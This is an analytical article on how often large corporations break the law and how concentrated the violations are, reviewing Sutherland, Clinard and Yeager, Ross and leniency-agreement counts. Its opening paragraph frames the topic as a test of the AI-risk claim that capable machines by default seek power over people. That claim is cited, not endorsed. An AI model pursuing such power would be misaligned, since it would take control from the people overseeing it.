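# How common serious lawbreaking is among large corporations, and how far it is concentrated in a few

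## What counts as a corporate violation and how its frequency is measured

Since the 1940s, criminologists have counted how often courts and regulators found that large companies had broken the law. These counts are relevant to whether agents that seek gain usually commit serious breaches of the rules around them, or whether only some do. The same question comes up in debates about AI risk, where some writers expect that a capable machine will by default take power away from people. They base this on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful, such as resources and power. Large corporations are a workable test case because they pursue gain, have a great deal of power, and have left a public record of violations going back more than a century. However, the counts depend on what is treated as a violation, and researchers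 have defined that differently.

### Three kinds of law

A corporate violation is a breach of criminal, civil or administrative law that a court, an agency or a researcher attributes to a firm. In a criminal case, a public prosecutor has to prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. A convicted firm cannot be imprisoned, but it pays a fine and carries the stigma of the conviction. In a civil case, a government body or an injured party sues for money or an injunction (a court order to stop), and usually has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not. In an administrative case, a regulator resolves the matter itself with a warning, an order or a penalty.

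The same conduct can be handled in any of these ways. Under the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, a violation is a crime that the government may prosecute. The government may instead ask a court for an injunction, and a competitor who has lost money may sue for three times the damage. Later amendments gave a role to the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator that can accept a firm's promise to stop or issue a "cease and desist" order. So two firms that rig prices in the same way can be counted in different categories solely because different officials took up their cases.

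Edwin Sutherland, the American sociologist who coined the phrase "white-collar crime", argued from this overlap in *Is "White Collar Crime" Crime?* (1945) that all the routes should count. He had collected 547 decisions against the 70 largest US industrial and mercantile corporations under four kinds of law: antitrust, false advertising, labor relations, and patents, copyrights and trademarks. Criminal courts had made only 49 of them, or 9%. Sutherland held that an act is a crime if the law makes it punishable, whether or not anyone punishes it, just as a thief on probation has still committed larceny. By that test, 473 of the decisions were findings of crime. He set aside the other 74, all infringement cases, as inconclusive.

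Whether the Justice Department prosecuted a case criminally also seems to have depended on who the defendant was. Between 1890 and 1929 it brought 438 successful actions under the Sherman Act, using criminal prosecution in 27% of those against businesses and 71% of those against trade unions. If prosecutors are less likely to bring criminal charges against respectable defendants, conviction counts partly reflect respectability as well as how often defendants broke the law.

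Paul Tappan objected in 1947 that an act is a white-collar crime only once the criminal law, which requires intent and proof beyond reasonable doubt, has identified it as one. Simpson (2019) reports in *Reimagining Sutherland 80 years after white-collar crime* that the debate continues. The Heritage Foundation's *The Sociological Origins of "White-Collar Crime"* similarly complains that Sutherland equated regulators' adverse decisions with criminal convictions. Sutherland had defended his approach by arguing that ordinary criminal law also drops the proof of intent for some offenses, such as bigamy and passing bad checks. But he conceded that corporations probably faced decisions without the usual protections more often than other defendants did.

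The critics have a point about the word, since a warning letter to a chemical plant is poor evidence of criminality. But the answer to a question about how gain-seeking agents behave depends on what the firm did and how much harm followed, and the type of court that heard the case is a weak guide to either. Dropping the civil and administrative cases would also distort the picture badly, because it would leave out nearly all the pollution and price-fixing. Simpson, a criminologist at the University of Maryland, describes a collection of 10,812 federal cases against large US companies, mostly from 1996 to 2013. About 57% were administrative, 38% civil and under 5% criminal. Accounting fraud and bribery made up 26% of all the cases but 92% of the criminal ones. Prosecutors brought only 42 of the 7,988 environmental and anti-competitive cases as crimes.

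### Actions begun and concluded, parents and subsidiaries

An enforcement action is a formal step by an agency or court against a firm. A dataset can record it when it begins, which Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) compare to an arrest, or when it ends, which they compare to a conviction. Their review, *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, covered 33 studies with at least five years of data each. Seventeen studies used concluded actions, nine used actions begun, four mixed them, and two used companies' own reports. The reviewers could not tell which measure the remaining study used.

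A count of enforcement actions begun will include some firms that did nothing wrong. A count of concluded actions avoids most of that error, but it misses cases that agencies dropped for reasons other than innocence. It also usually includes settlements, which a firm can accept without admitting that it broke the law. In 1921, by Sutherland's account, the big meat packers accepted a court decree in an antitrust case while insisting that they had not knowingly violated any law. They then spent most of the next ten years fighting to change the decree.

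A corporation's violation count also depends on whether its subsidiaries' violations are included. A large corporation is typically a parent company that owns subsidiaries, each a separate legal person. Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in an Australian study summarized by Kluin and colleagues, examined 33 parent companies and their 1,908 subsidiaries and found that the offending was largely in wholly owned subsidiaries. A researcher who searches the records only for the parent's name can miss most of it.

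### Participation, frequency and concentration

Ten invented firms, followed for ten years, are enough to show how the main measures work.

| Firm | Violations in ten years | Of these, serious | Facilities | Annual sales ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 2 | 70 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
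| H | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| I | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| J | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 24 | 3 | 115 | 65 |

*Participation* is the share of firms with at least one violation in the period. Six of the ten firms have at least one, so participation is 60%. *Frequency* is the number of violations per firm, which is 24 divided by 10, or 2.4. Criminologists often divide by the number of active offenders instead, which gives 24 divided by 6, or 4.0, so readers need to check which measure a study uses. The median firm in this table has one violation, so neither average describes a typical firm.

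*Concentration* is the share of all violations that the worst firms committed. Firm A accounts for 14 of 24, or 58%, and A and B together for 79%. The share depends on how many firms count as the worst, so it means little without that cut-off. Simpson reports that among Dutch chemical companies between 2006 and 2017, 6.9% of firms accounted for 24.5% of the safety violations, and 26.7% accounted for 61%. A *repeat offender* is a firm with two or more violations in the period. A, B and C are repeat offenders, making up 30% of all firms and half of those with any violation.

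Most firms in this table broke the law, but one firm committed most of the violations. Quoting only the first fact makes lawbreaking sound normal for companies, while quoting only the second makes it sound limited to a few deviant firms.

### What moves a base rate

A base rate is how often something occurs in a defined group over a defined period, before considering anything about an individual case. For the ten firms, the base rate of any violation over ten years is 60%. Published base rates for real companies look contradictory. Kluin and colleagues found some studies in which offending was common and others in which most firms never faced a formal action. Differences in samples, offense types and legal responses can change the rate greatly, and Kluin and colleagues suggest that these differences, along with biases in official data, may explain the disagreement.

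The measured frequency of violations depends on which offenses count. Counting only serious violations lowers participation among the ten firms from 60% to 20% and leaves out firm B, the second-worst offender by count. Each study or agency has its own rule for what is serious, so even two "serious" figures may not be comparable. Many studies also look at only one area of law, so an antitrust study can miss a company that illegally pollutes a river. Of the 27 studies in the review that followed the same firms over time, seven dealt with antitrust and six with the environment.

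The length of the window matters at least as much. Suppose that every firm has a 5% chance of a violation each year, independent of its own past and of what other firms do. The chance of staying clean for *n* years is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the share of firms with at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

The share of firms with at least one violation would be 5% after one year, about 10% after two, 40% after ten and 90% after 45. (Forty-five years is roughly the average span of the 70 company histories in Sutherland's 1949 book.) Every firm in this model has the same chance of a violation each year, and that chance never changes. Yet violations would look rare in one year of data and nearly universal in 45. Longer periods also produce more "repeat offenders". After 45 years, about two-thirds of these identical firms would have violations in two or more separate years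 by chance alone.

Suppose instead that one firm in ten has a 50% chance of a violation each year and the other nine never offend. The yearly figure is still 5%, but participation climbs to about 10% within a few years and stays there. The two cases look the same in a single year of data. They can be distinguished over a long window, but only if the yearly rate is also known, because a long-run participation figure is nearly impossible to interpret on its own.

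The remaining choice is which firms to include in the denominator. Most of the studies in the review used large public companies, often from lists such as the Fortune 500. Restricting the table to the five firms with the highest sales (B, A, E, C and G) raises participation from 60% to 80%. The treatment of subsidiaries can change the results even more. If A is only a holding company and its 14 violations happened at seven subsidiaries, two at each, then listing those subsidiaries in place of A makes a group of 16 firms. Participation rises from 60% to 75%, while the share of the worst single firm, which is now B, falls from 58% to 21%, even though the violations are the same.

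Firms also leave the group when they merge or go bankrupt. A study that includes only companies that lasted the whole period may therefore cover firms that were more careful or luckier than the rest.

### Counts, rates and the work of enforcers

Firm A committed 58% of the violations in the table, but it also runs 70 of the 115 facilities (61%). Its rate of 0.20 violations per facility is almost the same as the group average of 0.21, while B has 1.0 and D has 0.5. Dividing by sales instead changes the order. B, which earns a lot from few sites, has only 0.2 violations per billion dollars of annual sales, compared with 0.7 for A and 1.0 for D. D's high rate is based on a single violation, a common problem with rates for small firms.

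Whether to use a count of violations or a rate depends on the question. A count shows how much of the total comes from a few firms, and is the better measure when the concern is damage. A rate comes closer to showing whether one firm breaks rules more readily than another with the same opportunities, so it should divide violations by something that tracks those opportunities. The number of facilities seems a sensible divisor for spills and workplace injuries, which can happen at any site, but much less so for accounting fraud, which may need only a head office.

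These calculations all rely on the official record, which includes only the violations that officials found and chose to pursue. According to Sutherland, the Federal Trade Commission in the 1940s examined several hundred thousand advertisements a year, judged about 50,000 probably false, and picked out about 1,500 as patently false. A different threshold would have produced a different number of violations from the same advertisements. Sutherland's *White Collar Crime* (1949) quotes a magazine article by Lowell Mason, a member of that commission, who wrote that under the "hit-or-miss" method of prosecution, little more than the law of averages kept a businessman from an indictment or an agency's complaint.

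The timing of the decisions gives the same impression. The corporations in Sutherland's 1945 paper had existed for about forty years on average, but 63% of the decisions against them fell in the nine years from 1935 to 1943. If the decisions had been spread evenly, a little over a fifth would have fallen in those years. Sutherland's explanation was that businessmen had lost prestige because of the Depression, and that the government had multiplied its enforcement budgets and passed new laws. The new laws must account for some of the increase, since nobody could have violated the labor relations act before it was passed in 1935. Conduct is unlikely to have worsened enough to account for the rest.

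A firm's total also depends partly on which records researchers search. Dozens of US federal agencies and similar agencies in the 50 states keep records in their own formats, and Simpson notes that no systematic count of business offenses exists. Each research team has to match cases to companies itself.

Enforcement can also affect how many violations a single firm has on record. Kluin and colleagues point out that inspectors who find a violation, especially a serious one, will return to check whether the firm has fixed it, and may find more violations on that visit. A firm can therefore become a repeat offender partly because its first violation led to a second inspection.

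## The first surveys of enforcement records, by Sutherland and by Clinard and Yeager

Many of the figures that people still quote about corporate lawbreaking come from two American surveys, thirty years apart. Sutherland followed 70 corporations through their whole histories, while Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager looked at 582 corporations over two years. Both surveys relied on official records, which are incomplete. Sutherland found that nearly every firm was a repeat offender, while Clinard and Yeager found that about 40% had no violations. Much of this difference arises because Sutherland's survey covered a far longer period.

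### Sutherland's seventy corporations

In *White Collar Crime* (1949), Sutherland added offenses against investors and the state to the count he had published four years earlier. Over an average of about 45 years, courts and commissions made 980 decisions against the 70 corporations, or 14 per corporation. In the chapter "White Collar Crime Is Organized Crime", he reported that 68 of the 70 (97.1%) had two or more such decisions, and he called them recidivists.

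Sutherland concluded that the violations were deliberate and organized, and resembled the work of professional thieves. Corporations offended persistently, he argued, and no official procedure had done much to reform them or deter others. He also argued that they offended far more often than prosecutors noticed. The utilities magnate Samuel Insull reportedly said during his trial that he had only done what all other businessmen were doing. In Sutherland's account, businessmen felt contempt for the law, and one who broke it did not lose standing among his peers. His example was Leonor Loree, chairman of a railroad that planned to buy shares in another line. According to official complaints, Loree first bought 14,000 of those shares for himself and made $144,707 at his own company's expense. He handed over the profit when a lawsuit was imminent, and after the publicity he became president of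 the New York Chamber of Commerce.

The 97.1% figure gives little support for this because it covers 45 years. The average of 14 decisions per corporation works out to about one every three years, or 0.62 in an average two-year period. In such a period, at least 38% of the corporations therefore had no decisions, and the share was higher if any corporation had more than one. Someone who saw only two years of Sutherland's records would have found far fewer recidivists.

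Sutherland also used "recidivist" more loosely than it is used for people. A thief becomes a recidivist by stealing again after a conviction. Sutherland required only two adverse decisions, even if both concerned conduct from before the first one. The offender could also be an organization with thousands of employees. He defined crime broadly, and the book again drew mostly on decisions by civil courts and regulators. Counting only convictions would have made the share of recidivists much lower.

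A count of decisions cannot show intent, and for that Sutherland relied on case histories and on what businessmen told him. One chief executive said in confidence that when an inventor asked too much for a patent, the company would study the plans and then "invent around" it. That is decent evidence about that executive, but Sutherland picked his illustrations and never estimated how many of the 980 decisions involved deliberate lawbreaking. Readers of the 1949 edition could not check the cases, because he identified the corporations only by numbers and letters and left out the case citations, which would have revealed their names.

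Sutherland did show that, over several decades, almost every very large American corporation lost at least two cases of some kind. This finding is useful, though narrower than his conclusion.

### How Clinard and Yeager built their survey

Clinard, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, and Yeager worked with a small team on a grant of about $248,000 from the US Justice Department. Their report, *Illegal Corporate Behavior*, came out in 1979, and their book *Corporate Crime* followed in 1980.

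Clinard and Yeager began with 620 of the country's largest manufacturing, wholesale, retail and service companies, each with annual sales of at least $300 million. They dropped 38, more than half of them because the company had not been an independent parent for the full two years. That left 582 corporations with average sales of $1.7 billion, of which 477 were manufacturers (including a few mining companies). The sample excluded banks, insurers, utilities, transport and communications companies, and nearly all subsidiaries. The original 620 companies owned roughly 9,000 subsidiaries in the United States, and Clinard and Yeager covered only the 101 largest, as separate firms.

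For each corporation the team looked for actions by 24 federal agencies in 1975 and 1976. They combined four sources:

- records from the agencies themselves, published and unpublished
- commercial services that report legal decisions to lawyers
- the annual reports that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator
- a computer search of newspapers and trade journals

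Most of the data came from the agencies' own records, and every source was incomplete. One agency sent photocopies of more than a thousand orders, which the team had to search for the relevant names. Mine safety officials filed their cases by mine rather than by parent company. The tax authorities could not release most of their records. A company had to tell the SEC about a claim for damages only if the claim exceeded 10% of its current assets. Current assets averaged $595 million in this sample, so a $50 million claim could go unreported. When the team wrote to the lawyers of 35 corporations for details, 25 never replied and only one sent anything useful.

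The report's summary puts the undercount at one-third or more of the federal government's actions, but a later chapter puts it at one-fourth or one-third at most. If one-third is right, the true number of actions was about 50% higher than the number found.

Clinard and Yeager counted cases separately for each firm, so a price-fixing conspiracy among four firms counted as four cases. Several suits against one firm over the same facts counted as one. They counted a case as a violation as soon as an agency began it. This probably added few innocent firms, since only 33 of the 1,553 cases (2.1%) were dismissed, although some were still pending when the team stopped collecting data.

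They sorted the violations into six main types:

- *administrative*: disobeying an order, or failing to file or keep required papers
- *environmental*: air and water pollution
- *financial*: hidden payments, false accounts, overcharging, tax fraud
- *labor*: discrimination, unsafe workplaces, illegal tactics against unions
- *manufacturing*: unsafe, contaminated or mislabeled products
- *unfair trade*: price-fixing and other antitrust offenses, false advertising

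A small seventh group held the leftovers. Antitrust cases and illegal payments also got chapters of their own.

### Serious, moderate and minor

Three agencies supplied a basis for ranking individual cases. The Food and Drug Administration already sorted product recalls into three classes, from a reasonable chance of death or serious harm down to little danger. The workplace safety agency labeled its own citations. Under the Coast Guard's thresholds, a spill of more than 100,000 gallons was serious, one of 50,000 or more was moderate, and anything smaller was minor.

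For the other agencies, the team ranked the cases itself. It asked, among other things, whether the firm had done the same thing before, whether it knew it was breaking the law, how much money the victims lost, and whether unsafe goods had reached consumers. In borderline cases, the team favored the corporation. By rule, paperwork offenses were always minor, SEC cases were always serious, and antitrust cases were never minor.

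Ranking violations by seriousness involves judgment, and Clinard and Yeager acknowledged that not all readers would agree with theirs. Among manufacturers, 73% of the trade violations were ranked serious, compared with 4% of the environmental ones. This gap reflects the ranking rules, under which a spill of 49,000 gallons counted as minor. Repetition could raise a violation's ranking, so repeat offenders have more serious records partly by definition. The team also could not rank 258 of the manufacturers' cases, 214 of them environmental, so the figures for serious and moderate violations may be too low for polluters.

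### How many firms offended, and how often

Of the 582 corporations, 232 (40%) faced no new action in the two years. The other 350 had 1,553 cases, an average of 4.4 each. Among the 477 manufacturers, 300 had at least one case, and those 300 averaged 4.8. Almost half of the manufacturers (222) had at least one serious or moderate violation, and those 222 averaged 3.1 such violations.

The number of cases per company varied widely around these averages, and one corporation had 62. One hundred manufacturers had a single case, and another 200 (42%) had more than one within two years. Of all the manufacturers, 83 (17.4%) had five or more cases of any kind, and 32 (6.7%) had five or more serious or moderate ones.

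Clinard and Yeager concluded from the 40% of corporations without any action that a corporation does not need to break the law to compete successfully. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a firm with a clean record in 1975 and 1976 may have had cases in 1974 or 1977, or may have broken the law without anyone noticing. Sutherland regarded nearly all the corporations in his sample as habitual criminals, yet at least 38% of the sample would have looked clean in an average two-year period.

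Sutherland's corporations averaged 0.31 decisions a year, and Clinard and Yeager's averaged 1.33 cases. But the later survey counted warnings and product recalls, and by 1975 the government had agencies for pollution, workplace safety and consumer products that had not existed in Sutherland's day. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that lawbreaking rose fourfold.

The punishments were mostly light. Administrative measures made up more than 85% of all sanctions, and agencies used warnings twice as often as any other kind. More than 80% of the fines were for $5,000 or less, and fewer than 1% exceeded $1 million. Sixteen executives went to prison, for an average of 37 days. Clinard and Yeager thought that small enforcement staffs and good corporate lawyers explained much of this leniency, so the light penalties may not mean that the violations were trivial. They also warned that one corporate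 case can do more damage than a very large number of ordinary crimes. A price-fixing conspiracy among makers of electrical equipment had cost its victims more than $2 billion, which exceeded the total cost of the roughly three million burglaries in a typical year. A count of cases doesn't reflect such differences in harm, because it gives each conspirator's part in the scheme the same weight as a late report to an agency.

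Large corporations had more violations per firm than smaller ones, but no more relative to sales, and perhaps slightly fewer. Those with sales of $1 billion or more made up 42% of the sample and had 71% of the violations and 67% of the serious and moderate ones. Large manufacturers averaged 5.1 violations each, and small ones 0.9. But even if every smaller firm had been at the top of its size band, the large corporations would still have made about 74% of the sample's total sales.

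### The 38 manufacturers with half of the violations

The best-known figure from the survey is that 38 manufacturers, 8% of those surveyed, accounted for about half of all violations. It comes from a short passage on corporations with ten or more actions. The report gives these firms' 892 violations, an average of 23.5 each, as 51.7% of the total.

For this passage Clinard and Yeager counted separate charges, up to five per case, rather than cases. The 892 violations therefore should not be divided by the total of 1,553 cases, which would give 57%. Counted by charge, the 477 manufacturers had 1,724 violations, and 892 is 51.7% of that total. It is 48% of the 1,860 violations by all 582 corporations.

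They did not say how many cases the 38 firms had, but the number can be estimated from their tables. The manufacturers had 1,451 cases. Firms with one to five cases had 472 of these, so the 70 firms with six or more had the other 979. If 38 of the 70 had at least ten cases each, the remaining 32 had six to nine each, or 192 to 288 together. That leaves 691 to 787 cases for the 38, which is about half (48% to 54%) of the manufacturers' total.

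The share varies a good deal by type of violation, though:

| Type of violation | Manufacturers with at least one | Violations by all 477 manufacturers | Violations by the 38 | Share of the 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 118 | 623 | 406 | 65% |
| Environmental | 129 | 507 | 300 | 59% |
| Labor | 112 | 263 | 68 | 26% |
| Administrative | 96 | 171 | 70 | 41% |
| Financial | 29 | 76 | 27 | 36% |
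| Unfair trade | 60 | 71 | 19 | 27% |
| Other | 12 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| All | 300 | 1,724 | 892 | 52% |

Product and pollution violations make up 79% of the 38 firms' total, and two narrower categories matter most. Eleven of the 38 had 188 of the 233 violations for mechanically hazardous products, the category that included vehicle defects, and twenty had 233 of the 311 water pollution violations. Outside these two categories, the 38 firms had 471 of the 1,180 violations, or 40%, which is five times their share of the manufacturers. The concentration is therefore real, although chance and firm size must account for part of it, but it is much weaker for offenses against workers and competitors and for financial offenses against customers than the famous figure suggests.

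### Vehicles, drugs and oil

Many of the violations also came from three industries. Clinard and Yeager could assign 445 manufacturers to an industry, and the makers of motor vehicles and parts, drug companies and oil refiners had almost half of all the cases in that group. About 90% of the firms in these three industries had at least one case, and about 80% had a serious or moderate one. All 17 drug companies had at least one. The averages in this table follow from the survey's counts:

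| Industry | Firms | Cases | Cases per firm | Serious or moderate cases | Serious or moderate per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 19 | 238 | 12.5 | 142 | 7.5 |
| Oil refining | 28 | 289 | 10.3 | 70 | 2.5 |
| Drugs | 17 | 134 | 7.9 | 81 | 4.8 |
| All others | 381 | 767 | 2.0 | 374 | 1.0 |
| All | 445 | 1,428 | 3.2 | 667 | 1.5 |

The three industries made up 14% of the firms but had 46% of the cases and 44% of the serious and moderate ones. These shares may partly reflect how the cases got into the data, so they don't by themselves show that something about these businesses leads to lawbreaking.

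Of the vehicle companies' 238 cases, 171 concerned products. Federal law required a manufacturer that discovered a safety defect to notify the government and the owners and to fix it. Clinard and Yeager counted the resulting recalls as enforcement actions even when the company had found the defect and started the recall itself, without any formal step by the agency. Such recalls made up nearly all of the vehicle safety agency's activity in their data. In two years the agency formally ordered only one corporation in the sample to recall a product and had to press four others to carry out recalls properly.

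They had two reasons for counting "voluntary" recalls as violations. Enforcement officials told them that these recalls usually followed government pressure or fear of bad publicity and lawsuits, and a defective car is a violation no matter who finds the defect. Both points are fair, but a company that recalls its own cars is at least partly obeying the law. Counting each recall as a violation can make a careful manufacturer look worse than one that keeps quiet about defects.

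Of the oil refiners' 289 cases, 229 were environmental, mostly water pollution. The Coast Guard, whose records were better than any other agency's, fined companies for every spill and gave the team a complete printout, from which the team counted only spills of 500 gallons or more. The team had few of the cases that the Environmental Protection Agency handled administratively when a factory discharged waste into a river. An industry that moves oil by ship was therefore much more likely to appear in the data than one that discharges waste from factories. Most of the spills were small, which is why only 24% of the refiners' cases were serious or moderate, compared with 60% for the vehicle and drug companies.

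Removing every product and environmental case from every industry tests how far these two problems explain the result. Of the 418 cases left, the three industries had 125, or 30%. That is about two per firm, compared with 0.8 per firm in the other industries, so perhaps half of the excess disappears. Some of the remaining excess may be due to firm size, because the industry comparison did not adjust for it and several of the country's largest corporations made cars or refined oil.

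### What profits and market structure could predict

Clinard and Yeager also tried to explain why some firms had more violations than others. Their main idea was that a firm in financial trouble is under more pressure to break the law. They studied 461 manufacturers, excluding mining companies, and divided each firm's violations by its sales. They left oil spills out of the overall rate because firms in some industries, such as clothing, are very unlikely to have one, and they analyzed product violations separately for the same reason.

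For each firm they calculated accounting ratios, such as profit relative to assets, using both the average for 1971 to 1975 and the trend over those years. They made similar calculations for whole industries. They also measured each firm's size, growth, foreign sales, number of lines of business and strength in its markets, and whether a few companies dominated those markets.

The financial results mostly went the way the authors expected. Of the 18 statistically significant associations, 14 linked worse performance to more violations. For trends, 10 out of 11 did. But the effects were small, and the financial measures explained only 2% to 7% of the variation between firms. Even those percentages may be too high, because the method started with all the measures and discarded the weakest until only significant ones remained, which tends to leave in some coincidences. The authors suggested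 a reason the percentages could instead be too low. They had profits only for whole companies, and a violation might come from one struggling division inside a healthy conglomerate.

Market structure was no better a predictor. It had the expected effect on some types of violation, the opposite effect on others, and no effect on the rest. Together, firm and industry characteristics predicted product violations fairly well but little else.

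Because their other variables had failed to explain the violations, Clinard and Yeager suggested that economic pressure leads to violations mainly in a corporate environment that tolerates unethical conduct. This may well be true, and it would fit Sutherland's picture of businessmen who admire each other's evasions. But the survey provides no evidence for it, because the team had no measure of a firm's culture.

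The regressions cannot show whether profit-seeking itself leads to violations, because every firm in the sample was trying to make money. This limits their use for the larger question about agents that seek gain. They can only show whether extra financial strain increases violations, and it seems to do so slightly.

### Young's critique

Young (1981) assessed the 1979 report from a Marxist point of view and praised it for including civil and administrative cases and for separating the offenses of corporations from those of their employees. But Young wrote that even after the survey, nobody knew how many crimes a company commits in a year, how well the government polices companies, or whether corporate crime is increasing.

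All of that is correct, and Clinard and Yeager would have agreed with most of it. They described official actions as possibly the tip of the iceberg. They considered studying trends but gave up the idea because enforcement budgets and policies kept changing and many of the laws were new. Young also pointed out that the survey covered about 600 of the country's two million corporations. One cannot extend its rates to the rest, and it is unclear whether they would be too high or too low. State officials told the team that large corporations were generally more careful than small ones and that their violations were less flagrant, but those officials dealt mostly with small firms.

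Young's main complaint was that Clinard and Yeager left class struggle, the rate of profit and competition out of their theory, and so could not see that "capital must commit crime to survive". This is partly wrong about the survey's design, because they did test profitability and market concentration, and neither explained much. If firms had to break the law to survive, one would also expect failing firms to have far worse records than thriving ones, but the difference was small. The survey gives Young's theory very little support, although it cannot rule the theory out, because the 232 firms without a case may have avoided detection.

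Young's objection that the report mostly wrote "violation" where it should have written "crime" is weaker. The same article wrongly describes the 1,553 cases as "findings of guilty", a mistake that the word "violation" prevents. The cases were actions that an agency had begun, usually under administrative law, and many of them led to a warning or a recall.

Young wanted public ownership of all corporations as a remedy and predicted lower crime rates under socialism. The survey cannot test this prediction because it included no publicly owned companies to compare with the private ones. On the milder proposal of federal charters for corporations, Young observed that closer federal supervision would probably raise the rate of reported crime more than it lowered the actual rate.

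The most damaging objection is that the survey leaves out legal harm. Young gave the examples of companies that ship milk out of countries where children are starving, and of manufacturers that sell unsafe pesticides and contraceptives in poor countries. The survey could include such conduct only if it broke an American law, and large corporations have some influence over what those laws forbid. If a company persuades lawmakers to permit what it wants to do, even a complete count of enforcement actions would not include that conduct. The most powerful firms are best placed to influence the law in this way.

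## Counts of prosecutions, settlements and fines

Most of the cases in Clinard and Yeager's survey ended in a warning, a recall or a small fine. To measure how often companies commit grave offences, several researchers have counted only serious crimes or only conduct that a court or prosecutor punished. On most of these counts, far fewer companies offended. But the results also depend heavily on which companies prosecutors charge and which they let off with a settlement.

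### Serious crimes among large companies

*How Lawless Are Big Companies?* (Ross 1980), a cover story in the business magazine *Fortune*, surveyed 1,043 major corporations over the 1970s. It counted only bribery, criminal fraud, illegal political contributions, tax evasion and criminal antitrust violations, and only cases that ended in a federal conviction or in a consent decree or similar settlement, in which the company typically promises not to repeat the conduct. By this standard, 117 corporations, or 11%, had committed at least one serious offense, and some had committed several.

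Clinard and Yeager found that 60% of the corporations they studied had at least one case within two years. In Ross's sample, the share for any two years of the decade cannot have exceeded 11% and was probably much lower. Some of the gap may be due to company size, since Ross looked at nearly twice as many firms and so must have included smaller ones, but most of it must come from differences in which offenses were counted.

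The 11% is a minimum, because bribery and tax evasion are deliberately hidden and so harder to detect than an oil spill. It also includes settlements, and a company may settle a case that it could have won.

Ross concluded that corrupt practices were endemic to certain industries and situations, though not to business as a whole. In the beer and liquor trade, for example, regulation limited the normal ways of winning customers, so producers often gave retailers illegal rebates and free merchandise. Companies run as separate profit centers were also at risk. Their managers had full responsibility and were judged strictly on results, and some broke the law when a recession or a new competitor squeezed margins. Financial pressure plausibly explains the cases Ross described, but Clinard and Yeager's regressions suggest that it explains little of the difference in lawbreaking between companies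 in general.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni found a much higher rate for an overlapping period. Multinational Monitor (1990) reported his finding that 62% of Fortune 500 firms were involved in at least one illegal act between 1975 and 1984, and that 15% committed five or more violations. The size of Fortune 500 companies cannot alone explain the difference from Ross's result, because even if all 117 of Ross's offenders had been on the list, they would have made up only 23% of it. Etzioni must have counted a wider range of conduct.

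*On the dynamics of corporate size and illegal activity* (Dalton and Kesner, 1988) found 334 antitrust violations among the 384 companies that stayed on the Fortune 500 for five years in a row. The larger companies had many more violations and were more likely to offend again.

An earlier paper, *Board Composition and the Commission of Illegal Acts* (Kesner, Victor and Lamont, 1986), apparently used the same 384 companies and explains how cases were counted. The data came from a legal publisher's reports of antitrust and unfair-trade cases from 1980 to 1984. A case counted if the company lost in court or accepted a consent decree, or if the case was still open but the court had found substantial merit in the charges. The companies averaged 0.90 cases each, those with at least one case averaged 3, and one company had 17. Dividing the first average by the second shows that about 30% of the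 companies had at least one case, although rounding in the published averages means the share could be anywhere from 26% to 36%.

Kesner and colleagues found no sign that outside directors, who don't work for the company's management, keep it from breaking the law (the correlation was -0.012). They also found that companies with more cases in the first half of the period tended to have more in the second half.

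| Survey | Firms | Years covered | What counted | Firms with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinard and Yeager | 582 | 2 | Any federal action, including warnings and recalls | 60% |
| Etzioni | 500 | 10 | Illegal acts | 62% |
| Kesner and colleagues | 384 | 5 | Antitrust and unfair-trade cases, civil and criminal | About 30% |
| Ross | 1,043 | About 10 | Five serious crimes | 11% |

The figures cover periods of different lengths. Clinard and Yeager's 60% would have been higher over ten years, so the gap between "any action" and "serious crime" is wider than the last column shows.

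Mokhiber's *The Top 100 Corporate Criminals of the 1990s* ranked companies that had pleaded guilty or no contest by the size of their criminal fines. Only six of them were repeat offenders within the decade. This is a strict test of repeat offending, because a company had to plead to two separate crimes, and by the 1990s prosecutors had begun to offer large companies a way to avoid pleading.

### Leniency agreements

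Under a *deferred prosecution agreement*, prosecutors file a criminal charge against a company but put it on hold. Under a *non-prosecution agreement*, they file no charge. In both cases the company pays a penalty, agrees to reforms and promises to commit no more crimes, sometimes under an outside monitor. If it keeps to the terms, usually for two or three years, prosecutors drop the matter. The company almost always accepts responsibility but is not convicted. The Justice Department reasons that a conviction can hurt shareholders, pensioners and employees who did nothing wrong. A convicted company may also lose the right to do business with the government.

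Prosecutors made fewer than five of these agreements a year before 2003 but more than 40 in both 2007 and 2010, according to *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (Claypool 2019). The number peaked at 101 in 2015, when 75 Swiss banks signed agreements under a special program for banks that had helped Americans evade taxes.

Claypool counted 535 agreements from 1992 to mid-2019. Thirty-eight companies faced another federal criminal action after signing one, and together they accounted for 78 of the agreements, or 15%. Twenty-four of them received at least one further agreement, and 25 pleaded guilty to a later crime (some did both). In 12 cases, the new action came before the old agreement had expired. Yet the department penalized a company for breaking its agreement only seven times in all, and in four of those it merely extended the agreement.

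Half of the 38 companies were banks or other financial companies, and 36 had appeared on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. Claypool took the 38 as evidence that the agreements do not prevent repeat offending. The agreements did fail to prevent it at these companies, but the report does not compare them with similar companies that prosecutors took to court, so it does not show whether prosecution would have worked better.

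The agreements also distort any count of convictions. About 70% of the 4,946 organizations that the federal government prosecuted between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees, according to Public Citizen's *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* (2025). Only about 6%, or roughly 300, had 1,000 or more. But Simpson cites an analysis of conviction data in which the percentage of firms convicted was highest among large firms, because there are so few of them.

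### Why a share of resolutions is not a share of firms

Between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal resolutions involve repeat offenders, according to a Justice Department figure given in Crime and Justice News' *DOJ Takes 'Carrots and Sticks' Approach to Corporate Crime*, which summarized a Reuters report. A *resolution* is the formal end of a criminal case against a company, such as a guilty plea or a leniency agreement. The figure is a share of these resolutions, so it does not mean that 10% to 20% of large companies are repeat offenders.

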